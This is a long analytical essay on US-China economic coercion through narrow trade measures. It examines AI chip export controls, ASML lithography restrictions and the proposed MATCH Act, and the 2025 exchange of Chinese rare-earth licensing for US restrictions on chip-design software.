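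Chinese AI companies have complained of the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In a technical report at the end of 2025, DeepSeek admitted that its newest model knew less about the world than the leading closed models, and said this was because it had been trained with less computation. Such statements are more persuasive than most because a company gains little by telling customers that its product is behind.

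The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by less than the difference in computing power might suggest. Epoch AI found in early 2026 that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four months to fourteen. In late 2026 the Chinese models were still some months behind. A lag of this size is a disadvantage in a fast-moving field, but no one can say how much of it the controls caused, because American companies were already ahead before October 2022 and have more money. The lag also does not measure every effect of a chip shortage. A company with too few chips may still train one very good model and then struggle to serve it to many users or to run enough experiments for the next one.

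### Are the controls working or speeding up substitution?

Beijing's own behaviour also strengthens the case for the controls. The government has had to hold back imports of Nvidia's H200 that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had American permission to buy, at a time when Chinese companies faced growing demand for computing power. If Chinese chips were as good and available in sufficient numbers, companies would buy them without being told to. The H200 dates from the generation before Blackwell, and by November 2026 Nvidia had begun shipping Blackwell's successor. Chinese companies still wanted the older chip, which suggests that domestic alternatives were scarce, worse, or both.

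The opposing case is that the controls strengthen the rivals that will make the controls useless. Huang argued for years that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market, and that the revenue lets them improve. There is evidence for the first part of this argument. Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies on the American lists formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers and bought more from their existing non-American suppliers, whose revenues and profits rose. The study also cites research showing that Beijing responded to the controls by subsidizing domestic innovation.

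Software may matter as much as hardware. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and switching to another maker's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. That work is a large part of what makes Nvidia hard to replace. But a company does most of it only once, so a Chinese developer that moved its models to Huawei's chips because it could not get Nvidia's has less reason to move back when the ban ends, and the next ban will hurt it less.

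In *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute said that Chinese chips can already do many inference tasks. In June, Huawei and a branch of China Mobile tested an inference system on a live network, using long inputs of the kind that suit the H200. Chen said that training the next generation of large models is much harder because thousands or tens of thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months. He thought that existing H20s and H200s could keep Chinese companies' current operations going for six to twelve months. One would expect a state newspaper to play down China's dependence on US chips, so the admission about training carries some weight.

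Much of the disagreement is about what China would have done without the controls. By 2022 the Chinese government was already trying to reduce its reliance on foreign chips, through plans such as Made in China 2025, published in 2015. It would have subsidised Huawei in any case. The controls probably did change the behaviour of private companies, which had preferred Nvidia's chips despite the government's wishes but now had a commercial reason to develop an alternative.

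Both sides can be right over different periods. The controls restrict China's supply of computing power immediately, while the substitutes they encourage take years to arrive. The controls may therefore be worthwhile if their purpose is to keep China behind during a short, decisive period of AI development. A sender that wants to be able to threaten a cut-off in a dispute ten years from now should worry much more about substitution.

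Loosening the controls did not reverse substitution either. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, Beijing limited purchases, although Huang's argument implies that renewed sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Beijing seems to have accepted a shortage now for the sake of independence later. This suggests that the controls, or the fear of new ones, had already had most of their effect in encouraging substitution, and that Washington could not undo it just by issuing licences.

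### A ban without a demand

We can learn little about coercion from this, because for most of the period China could do nothing to get the controls lifted. BIS justified the 2022 rule by pointing to the use of advanced chips in weapons, military planning and surveillance. Shortly before the rule came out, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that in technologies of this kind the United States had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible". That goal meant denying China the technology, and Beijing could not have satisfied it with any promise about its weapons or surveillance programmes.

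The January 2026 rule is similar in this respect, even though it loosened the controls. Its conditions concern the exporter, the buyer and the American market. A Chinese company can qualify by screening its customers, but none of the conditions depends on Chinese government policy. The rule justifies the relaxation as a way to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI and does not describe it as a reward for anything China has done.

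The chip controls provide evidence on the first two premises of the argument about narrow measures, but almost none on the third. The direct cost to the United States was low, and the chips were hard to replace. It is unknown whether the harm could have changed a Chinese policy, because Washington never said what China would have to do to get relief. As a means of denial, the controls on the most advanced chips have so far been a fair example of Drezner's exception for monopoly suppliers. China's models are behind and its companies are short of chips, but both would be true even if the controls had no coercive value.

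From mid-2025 the chips became part of a bargain. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the resumption of H20 sales to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets, and the H200 decision followed a meeting between the two presidents. But in these cases the United States was offering to lift an existing restriction, partly to end Chinese pressure. That is closer to Reagan's use of the pipeline ban in talks with his allies than to a threat to punish China unless it complied.

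### What the reversals did to belief

In 2025 the American government abruptly stopped sales of the H20 chip to China, which cost America's most valuable technology company billions of dollars. This should have strengthened China's belief that Washington will impose a narrow measure.

China has much less reason to believe that Washington will keep such a ban in place. Washington reversed the H20 stop after about three months. If Chen's estimate of six to twelve months is roughly right for other years, a three-month ban ends before existing stocks run out and does little harm. Within eight months of the H20 stop, Trump had agreed to allow sales of a far more powerful chip. His administration also dropped the Biden administration's January 2025 plan to cap exports of advanced chips country by country. A target that looked at this record would conclude that it should stockpile chips and wait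 for the ban to end.

Despite these reversals, Nvidia has been unable to sell its leading AI chips to China since 2022, under presidents of both parties. Blackwell remained banned even when the United States relaxed its control on second-best chips such as the H200. China could therefore reasonably expect the ban on the best chips to last and treat the rules for less advanced ones as negotiable.

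A reversal does not always weaken coercion, because a target has to believe that conceding will end the ban. Its effect depends on what the sender got in exchange. If Washington had relaxed the controls after China met a published condition, it would have shown that compliance brings relief. Instead, it relaxed them after lobbying by Nvidia and during a trade dispute in which China had leverage of its own. This shows Beijing that pressure works, which makes retaliation against the next narrow measure more likely.

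Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research academy, told Global Times that the United States imposes chip restrictions, "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". He spoke after Nvidia's halt in November 2026, though the company had not said that Washington had revoked anything. In his view, neither the bans nor the permissions are reliable. A Chinese company that believes this will buy American chips when it can but keep investing in alternatives.

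China's limits on H200 imports could mean that its leaders think American supply is unreliable, or simply that they want to protect Huawei. We have no direct evidence of what they believe. Either way, the limits weaken a future threat, because withholding a good does little harm to a target that has already decided to go without it. In the invented example from the first section, the target lost 25 if it was cut off from the chokepoint good and 20 if it conceded. If it has already given up a third of its supply, and the harm shrinks in proportion, it loses only about 17 from a cut-off, so it refuses to concede even if it is certain that the ban will last.

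## Lithography machines and the need for Dutch and Japanese agreement

China is short of AI chips partly because it is short of the machines that make them. The most important are lithography machines, which come from ASML and its Japanese rivals. No American company competes with them. Foreign companies would therefore bear most of the cost of the lithography ban Washington wants, and Washington has to persuade their governments or override them.

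### What the machines do

A lithography machine shines light onto a patterned plate called a mask, then uses lenses or mirrors to shrink the image onto a silicon wafer. The narrowest line it can print in one exposure is roughly

narrowest line = k × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the chemicals and printing techniques, and for dense patterns it cannot go below 0.25.

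The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). They are called immersion machines because they keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. If k is 0.28, they can print lines about 40 nanometres wide. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, so although most have an NA of only 0.33, they can print lines about 11 nanometres wide with the same k.

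A factory without EUV machines can still make finer patterns by splitting one layer of a chip across several DUV exposures. Each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last, so the factory finishes fewer wafers and spoils more chips. DUV machines are a poor substitute for EUV machines, but they are good enough that the US government wants to restrict them too.

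EUV light is hard to make and handle. ASML's machines produce it by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser tens of thousands of times a second. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. ASML spent about two decades developing the technology, while its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon gave up. ASML also depends on specialist suppliers such as the German companies Zeiss, for optics, and Trumpf, for lasers. A Chinese rival would have to match these suppliers as well as ASML.

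Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the inputs to AI on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. Leading-edge lithography has a single supplier, so it scores the maximum of 10,000 (100²), compared with 8,100 for advanced chip packaging, 4,174 for the fast memory used in AI chips and 1,410 for cloud computing. Akimitsu also argues that such inputs are too small a part of the final product's cost for a higher price to matter much, so the real threat is losing them altogether. The index does not measure how soon the loss would hurt, which is its main weakness when applied to lithography.

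### Tightening since 2019

China has never received an EUV machine. The Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship one there expire in 2019, under American pressure, and has not issued another. Controls on other machines came later:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts American chipmaking tools and bars Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories |
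| January 2023 | The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reach an unpublished agreement on tighter controls |
| July 2023 | Japan requires licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for ASML's newer immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i up |
| October 2023 | The United States restricts an older immersion machine, the NXT:1980Di, at advanced Chinese factories |
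| September 2024 | The Netherlands takes over licensing of that machine and a similar one |
| December 2024 | The United States extends its rules to more foreign-made tools but exempts the Netherlands and Japan |

Japan's participation matters because Nikon also makes immersion machines and could have kept selling them under a Dutch ban alone. The calculations for Russia showed that a ban does most of its damage when the last supplier joins.

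The resulting rules still let China buy a good deal of equipment. In October 2025 heise's *ASML's China revenue expected to collapse in 2026* described the NXT:1980Di as one of the machines ASML could still sell there. American rules also restrict sales to particular factories more tightly than the allied rules do, so a Dutch or Japanese company may be able to supply a customer that an American one has to refuse.

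Servicing is the other point of dispute. Chipmaking machines need spare parts, adjustment and software from their makers, and since 2024 the United States has pressed its allies to end this support for advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government can restrict some of it through its licences, but has not agreed to a general ban.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of Congress introduced a bill to remove these differences. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the original bill would have banned DUV exports to all of China, imposed restrictions on five named Chinese companies, and given allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls.

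The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a revised text from the same month, sets out how the pressure on allies would work:

1. Within 90 days, American agencies identify "key chokepoint" equipment, which China and other countries of concern cannot make in volume to a comparable standard. They also list the Chinese factories that make advanced chips.
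2. Meanwhile American diplomats ask allies to control that equipment throughout China, normally refuse exports of other tools and parts to the listed factories, and require licences for servicing there.
3. After 240 days, the agencies either certify that every allied supplier has complied or name those that have not. The commerce secretary can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days.
4. The United States then applies its own controls to the named countries' exports. These can cover any foreign machine that contains controlled American parts, however few.
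5. If an ally later adopts matching controls, Washington can lift its own, but it must reimpose them if the ally weakens its rules.

The MATCH Act would expire after five years. A House committee approved it by 36 votes to 8, according to the unsigned briefing *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*. By October the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In late November Congress was negotiating over whether to attach the act to that bill. Press reports still gave the allies' deadline as 150 days, so the final terms were unsettled. In early December a vote was approaching, but the act was not yet law.

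The bill has most of what a low-cost threat needs to be credible: a stated demand, a deadline, an automatic penalty and a way to end the penalty by complying. But these terms apply to the Netherlands and Japan. The bill makes no demand that China could meet to avoid the ban, so it serves only to deny China the technology.

### The Dutch refusal

The Netherlands has usually given way to Washington on ASML, though often under protest. This time the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the US chip export bill went "way too far". He said that if Congress passed it, the Dutch would ask the American administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). His first aim was to get it removed from the defence bill, because he thought its inclusion there had made it much more likely to pass soon (Xinhua, 2026, *The Netherlands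 strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill*).

On 30 November Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch against the MATCH Act at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Germany has its own interest in the dispute through Zeiss and Trumpf. Several ministers raised the bill with the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) quoted the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said that European controls were effective and had no leaks. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported that Brussels was considering countermeasures. Two days later, the same outlet's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH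 Act* (2026) reported that Dutch MPs had appealed directly to American lawmakers.

The quarrel resembles the one over the Soviet pipeline in 1982, when most of the European firms would probably have obeyed Washington if their governments had not intervened. ASML would probably obey too, because it needs American parts, including light sources that it makes in California. But if it disobeyed, Washington could not easily carry out a threat to cut off those parts, because ASML needs them to build machines for Intel and for TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips.

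A coerced ally may also enforce the rules less willingly. Dutch officials issue the licences, and Dutch engineers know which factories have which machines. If the Dutch government stopped sharing that information, the US government would find it harder to tell whether the ban was working.

### Who pays

ASML's published results give China's share of its machine sales, from which the last column follows:

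| Year | China's share of machine sales | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | €2.2 billion |
| 2023 | 29% | €6.4 billion |
| 2024 | 41% | €8.9 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | €8.1 billion |

Sales to China roughly quadrupled while the controls were tightening. China bought no EUV machines in these years, so all the revenue from China came from older kinds of lithography machine and measuring equipment.

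Some of this was buying ahead of the rules. China's share rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, just as the Dutch licensing rule took effect. But ASML was also working through old Chinese orders, which it could fill faster because other customers had postponed theirs. Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026) attributes much of the rise to that backlog. It also reports that in July 2025 ASML expected China to provide about 25 per cent of that year's sales. TrendForce, a market-research firm, notes that China's share then rose from 27 per cent in the second quarter to 42 per cent in the third. The *Financial performance* section of ASML's annual report says that the Chinese DUV business was stronger than expected.

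China's share of ASML's sales has fallen in 2026, but the value of sales to China has not, as many people predicted it would. ASML (2026) said in July that China would account for about 20 per cent of its total sales, including servicing and upgrades. In October the company forecast sales of €44–45 billion for the year, which implies nearly €9 billion from China. Under its forecast at the start of the year, 20 per cent would have been about €7.3 billion.

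The cost to ASML of losing this business is uncertain. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, and a Dutch MP called the bill "disastrous" for the company. But ASML cannot build machines fast enough for its other customers. It plans to raise EUV capacity by about 30 per cent in 2027 and perhaps by as much again in 2028, and Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026) reports that demand is growing faster still. Immersion machines are also in demand outside China, because factories that use EUV need them for a chip's less detailed layers. ASML could therefore probably find other buyers for many of the machines it now sells to China, at least until 2028. Servicing income would be harder to replace, and the bill would do more damage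 if it came into force during a slump.

The sender bears very little of the direct cost of restricting lithography machines, but more of the cost of restricting other chipmaking tools. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the three big American toolmakers, sell machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. The same briefing on the bill puts their combined revenue from China in 2025 at about $19 billion, twice what ASML has at risk. China's share of their sales rose from about a quarter in their 2023 fiscal years to around 40 per cent in 2024, then fell to about a third. China accounted for almost half of sales at Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, in the quarter to June 2024.

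Some of that American revenue is also at risk, because the House text would tighten Washington's own rules on the listed Chinese factories. But American companies already lose sales to allied competitors subject to looser rules, which gives them reason to support the bill's restrictions on those competitors. The House text also forbids a waiver that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. A Dutch minister may see this as industrial policy as much as security policy.

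China could also retaliate against the Netherlands rather than the United States. It did so in October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports of Nexperia's Chinese-made chips, European carmakers ran short, and the Dutch government suspended its order within weeks. Nexperia was a separate dispute, but it gives China a reason to think that the Dutch government would give way more easily than the US government.

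### Why a ban takes years to bite

Lithography machines, like the machine tools in Russia's factories, keep working after a ban on sales, and with maintenance they last for decades. Stopping sales therefore limits a chip factory's expansion but does not reduce its current output.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese factories have 100 working machines and plan to add 20 a year. The table shows how many fewer working machines than planned they would have under each measure. The second row assumes that they bought an extra year's supply before the ban. The third assumes that 2 per cent of working machines break down for good each month once the makers stop servicing them.

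| Measure | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales ban | 9% | 17% | 38% |
| Sales ban after stockpiling | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Ban on sales and servicing | 19% | 35% | 70% |

A sales ban alone would leave the factories with as many machines after three years as on the first day. Stockpiling delays any shortfall by a year. The MATCH Act's 240-day deadline, with a possible 60-day extension, would give Chinese buyers up to ten months to stockpile. The House text would require officials who extend the deadline to report what they are doing to prevent this. ASML's limited production capacity would also restrict how many machines Chinese buyers could stockpile.

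A servicing ban would take effect much sooner, which is why it is so contentious. ifeng's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says the bill could cover spare parts and maintenance for immersion machines that ASML has already delivered. No one outside the factories knows how fast those machines would fail. Chinese engineers could take parts from idle machines, buy them through third countries or learn to make them. They may also have stockpiled parts, which are much easier to store than machines. A failure rate of 2 per cent a month may therefore be far too high.

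### Getting more from the machines China has

The arithmetic above is based on the number of machines, but factories can also learn to get more chips out of each one. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, is the main example. In 2023 the research firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found a processor that SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process, without EUV. (Such labels name generations of technology and do not measure any part of the chip.) In December 2025 TechInsights identified a newer SMIC process, which it placed close to the 5-nanometre generation but well behind TSMC's and Samsung's versions. TSMC had begun mass production at 5 nanometres in 2020.

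Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, matters as much as the generation. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's AI chips had risen to nearly 40 per cent, from about 20 per cent a year earlier. Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes these figures, but if the report is right, the same machines could produce about twice as many working chips. Yields become harder to improve as they rise, so the next doubling would take longer.

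Chinese companies are also trying to replace ASML's machines. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing a Chinese-made immersion machine. In July 2026 rumours of a Chinese DUV breakthrough sent toolmakers' shares down sharply, according to Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026). Analysts cited in the briefing on the MATCH Act do not expect China to reproduce DUV lithography before about 2030.

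A Chinese EUV machine is further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A machine that works in a laboratory would still have to run day and night in a factory, and ASML took many years to make that step.

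ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that Chinese lithography companies had made no significant progress and lacked drive, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). ASML also tells legislators that a blockade would speed up Chinese toolmaking. The company has an interest in reassuring investors with the first claim and discouraging new controls with the second. The claims are still compatible, because a Chinese chipmaker has little reason to risk production on an untested domestic machine while it can buy a proven one from ASML, which a complete DUV ban would prevent.

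### A threat that has to work within months

China has no EUV machines to lose, so the United States has very little left to threaten it with there. The United States and the Netherlands could only offer to sell China the machines as a reward. That would be a large concession, because any machine sold to China would keep printing chips even if the deal later broke down.

A threat to stop selling DUV machines to China is credible if the allies agree, but it would be weak in a dispute that has to end within months. China's factories would keep running, and most of the loss would come in later years. A Chinese government that plans ahead might concede early to avoid that loss, but only if it expected the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to keep the ban in place for years. Their quarrel over the MATCH Act gives it reason to doubt that.

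Cutting off servicing is the only part of this chokepoint that might hurt China quickly. It works as a threat only while China still relies on foreign engineers and parts. If the MATCH Act ends most servicing at advanced factories regardless of what Beijing does, it will weaken those factories sooner, but Washington will lose the threat. A sender that wanted to keep the threat for a crisis would let servicing continue under short licences, limit the stock of spare parts in China, and agree beforehand with the Dutch and Japanese governments on what violation would end servicing.

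## Chip-design software and rare earths, 2025–2026: narrow measures on both sides

The 2025 trade dispute between China and the United States is a better test of coercion than the chip and lithography controls, because each government was willing to relax its narrow measure in return for concessions. The dispute began with a broad measure, but China later restricted exports of some rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in motors, electronics and weapons, and the United States restricted the software that engineers use to design chips. Each government got part of what it wanted.

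### Tariffs that lasted a month

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on goods from most of the world and warned other governments not to retaliate. The new rate for China was 34 per cent, on top of the 20 per cent he had imposed earlier in the year. China retaliated, and Trump raised the new rate on 8 April and again on 9 April. Chinese goods soon faced a tariff of 145 per cent and American goods one of 125 per cent, according to IBFD's *US and China Agree to Temporary 90-Day Tariff Reduction* (2025). Americans had bought about $440 billion of Chinese goods in 2024, so the tariff threatened American importers as well as Chinese exporters.

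On 12 May, after talks in Geneva, the United States and China agreed to cut their tariffs on each other by 115 percentage points, to 30 and 10 per cent respectively. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), each side suspended 24 of those points for 90 days and removed the other 91. In August they agreed to extend the suspension for another 90 days, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025).

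Tariffs this high work almost like an embargo, so their cost probably helps explain why they lasted only a month. By the time of the Geneva talks, American carmakers were also worried about running out of magnets.

### Seven metals and a slow licence

On 4 April China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, their compounds and the magnets that contain them. IMPRI, an Indian research institute, lists the seven as samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium.

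Magnets account for about 95 per cent of rare-earth consumption by value, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The strongest are made mainly of neodymium, iron and boron, with a little dysprosium or terbium to help them keep their strength in a hot motor. In 2024 China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 per cent and made 94 per cent of the finished magnets. The ores are fairly common, but few companies outside China can separate the chemically very similar elements and turn them into metal and magnets.

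The trade in rare earths is tiny. The US Geological Survey estimated that the United States imported about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals from all countries in 2024. Even with finished magnets added, this was far less than 1 per cent of the trade that Trump's tariffs covered. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) estimates that rare earths make up less than 1 per cent of a car's value, but a carmaker that cannot get them may be unable to finish the car.

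Chinese officials approved applications slowly, and exports fell sharply in April and May. A trade group that includes Ford warned the Trump administration in early May that carmakers might have to cut production or shut assembly lines, as Ford Authority (2025) reported. Ford then closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week. The plant probably lost less output than the closure suggests because, according to Argus Media's *Ford pauses production at Chicago plant*, Ford had brought forward a week of planned downtime. In June Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, described the supply of magnets as "hand-to-mouth" in an interview reported by Fortune (2025).

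Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift in Japan from 26 May to 6 June, Just Auto reported. Only some of these cars were hybrids, but Suzuki probably stopped the others too because running the factory for only part of the range would have been inefficient, according to Asia Business Daily's *Supply Chain Shock Hits US, Europe, and Japan*. A missing part can therefore halt production of goods that do not contain it. German companies warned that their stocks would last only until the end of June, according to an AFP report in Fortune (2025).

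The first stoppage came about five weeks after China began requiring the licences. A car factory uses up magnets every day, so a cut-off affects it far sooner than a ban on new lithography machines would affect a chip factory.

Prices also diverged between China and the rest of the world. The IEA found that magnets made outside China still cost significantly more after exports had recovered. In July 2026, *中國稀土禁令發威！氧化釔驚現 150 倍價差，西方半導體與軍工臨斷鏈危機*, an article on the Taiwanese site TechNews, reported a 150-fold price gap for the oxide of yttrium, a metal chipmakers need.

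### The software letters

China had promised in Geneva to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. Washington thought this included the rare-earth licences. However, the licences applied to buyers in every country, so Beijing could argue that they were not a measure against the United States. It kept the Geneva deal but delayed the licences. *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the delay as a way to bring the Americans back to negotiations.

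In late May BIS, the American export-control bureau, wrote to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, restricting their sales of chip-design software to China. Siemens's letter was dated 23 May, according to Verdict (2025). Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and withdrew its financial forecasts the same day (Synopsys, 2025). It also told its staff in China to halt sales and services.

The United States restricted several other exports at about the same time. It suspended GE Aerospace's licences to ship engines for the C919, a Chinese airliner, and other companies' licences to sell equipment to Chinese nuclear plants. In early June it began requiring licences for shipments to China of ethane, a gas used to make plastic. CSIS's *U.S.-China Trade Talks in London* (2025) cites the ethane rule as an example of how not to use export controls. Though narrow, the rule hit American producers hard, because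 China was buying about half of America's ethane exports and few other countries had the ships and plants to take the surplus.

American officials publicly tied easing export controls to the supply of rare earths. During talks in London on 9 June, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the United States would ease the controls once China agreed to release rare earths "in volume" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Later that month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that rare earths had to start flowing first (Fortune, 2025). On 27 June China's commerce ministry announced that it would approve eligible applications and that the United States would lift some of its restrictions (Caixin Global, 2025). On 2 July BIS withdrew its letter to Synopsys (Synopsys, 2025) and lifted the ethane rule.

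### What the software ban cost

Caixin Global's *U.S. Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025) valued the world market for this software at $15 billion in 2024, with about a quarter of that in China. Oman Observer's *US lifts curbs for chip design software due to trade war truce* (2025), a Reuters report, cited an estimate that the three companies held more than 70 per cent of the Chinese market. These figures imply sales of about $2.6 billion a year, or $300 million over six weeks. Some of those sales would have been delayed rather than lost.

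Synopsys is the clearest case of harm to a supplier. Its revenue from China fell from $990 million in its 2024 fiscal year to $814 million in 2025, according to YCharts' *Synopsys Inc (SNPS)* (2026). The ban explains only part of this drop. Visible Alpha's *Synopsys to see China revenue drop 16% YOY amid US export curbs* reported that its Chinese revenue was already down 29 per cent year on year in the last quarter before the ban.

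In September Synopsys published results for the quarter that included the ban. Net income had fallen from $408 million to $242.5 million. Revenue from design IP, the ready-made chip components it licenses, fell from $463.1 million to $427.6 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Shares of Synopsys crater after export restrictions derail China sales* (2025). The company cut its forecast of annual earnings per share by about 16 per cent and said it would reduce its staff by about 10 per cent. Its shares had their worst day on record, according to Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suffers Worst Rout Ever After Trade War Hits Sales* (2025).

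Not all of this was due to the ban. Chief executive Sassine Ghazi also attributed the weak design-IP business to trouble at a large chip-manufacturing customer and to the company's own decisions about where to put its engineers. He said the ban had made Chinese customers hesitate over long-term investments, according to Digitimes, so a short ban can lose a company business even after the government lifts it. The damage seems to have been temporary, since a year later Synopsys (2026) reported quarterly net income of $545.8 million and renewed growth in design IP.

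### Did the software ban work?

Unlike with the chip controls, the United States asked for something China could deliver, kept the restrictions in place until China acted, and then lifted them. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) notes that the London talks did not immediately end the ban. The consultancy thought the ban looked like a negotiating tactic, because a lasting ban would have been disproportionately disruptive.

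But we cannot tell how much the software ban influenced Beijing, which was also facing the loss of jet engines, nuclear equipment and ethane, and the risk that high tariffs would return. The ban lasted only six weeks, too short to do much damage, since designing an advanced chip usually takes more than a year. If it influenced Beijing, it was probably because Chinese officials feared it would last.

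The concession was also modest. A source familiar with the American discussions told Reuters that Washington had "escalated to de-escalate" and expected a return to the position of February or March. The United States gave up restrictions it had just imposed in exchange for part of the supply it had been receiving before April. China kept its licensing system and promised faster approvals only for manufacturers outside the military sector, according to *China Curbs on Rare Earths for US Weapons Weaken Trump's Tariff Hand*. The exact terms were unclear, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2025) noted that American officials had not formally confirmed those on export controls.

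The software ban is therefore decent evidence that one narrow measure can help to undo another, but much weaker evidence that such a ban could make China give up a policy it wanted before the dispute began. This result fits Drezner's model, which predicts only minor concessions between rivals that stand to lose similar amounts.

### The affiliates rule and China's wider controls

The truce lasted until the autumn. At the end of September BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to any business in which they owned at least 50 per cent. Until then, a listed Chinese company could often buy American technology through a subsidiary that was not on the list. The affiliates rule applied to many more buyers, though it covered no new goods. Exporters now had to find out who owned their customers.

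China responded on 9 October with its widest rare-earth controls so far. It added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the list, along with processing equipment and technology. It also required licences for foreign-made parts that contained Chinese rare earths or were made using Chinese technology. The United States had used similar extraterritorial controls against the Soviet pipeline and China's chip industry. Trump then announced an additional 100 per cent tariff and restrictions on software exports (Ma, 2025, *Here's how Trump can hit China's economy where it really hurts*).

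Neither the extra tariff nor the full Chinese controls took effect. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October and agreed to a truce, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) sets out from the American side. These were the main terms on trade restrictions:

| | Suspended or reduced from November 2025 | Still in force |
|---|---|---|
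| United States | Affiliates rule; measures against Chinese shipping; 10 points of the tariffs over fentanyl | 10 per cent tariff from April; controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools |
| China | October rare-earth controls; general ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States; retaliatory tariffs announced since March | April licensing of seven rare earths; ban on dual-use exports to the American military |

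China also agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies and to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028, roughly what it bought in 2024.

The two governments described the rare-earth terms differently. The White House said that China would issue "general licenses" and that this amounted to removing China's earlier controls. China's announcement had not mentioned them. Under Chinese law, a general licence lets an approved exporter make repeated shipments to named customers for up to three years. Geopolitechs' *General License for Rare Earths and Critical Minerals?* (2025) concluded that the April controls would remain but that eligible companies would get licences lasting longer than the previous six months.

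Later evidence supports this reading better than the American one. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that exporters still need case-by-case licences for the seven elements. Beijing can use these licences as leverage without announcing a new sanction. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry offered to keep facilitating licences for European buyers and asked Europe to help resolve licence applications involving Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026).

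Neither side made the truce permanent when the year ran out. On 9 November 2026 China paused its October controls for another two months, until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension of the affiliates rule to the same date. China later suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January, but kept the ban on sales to military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

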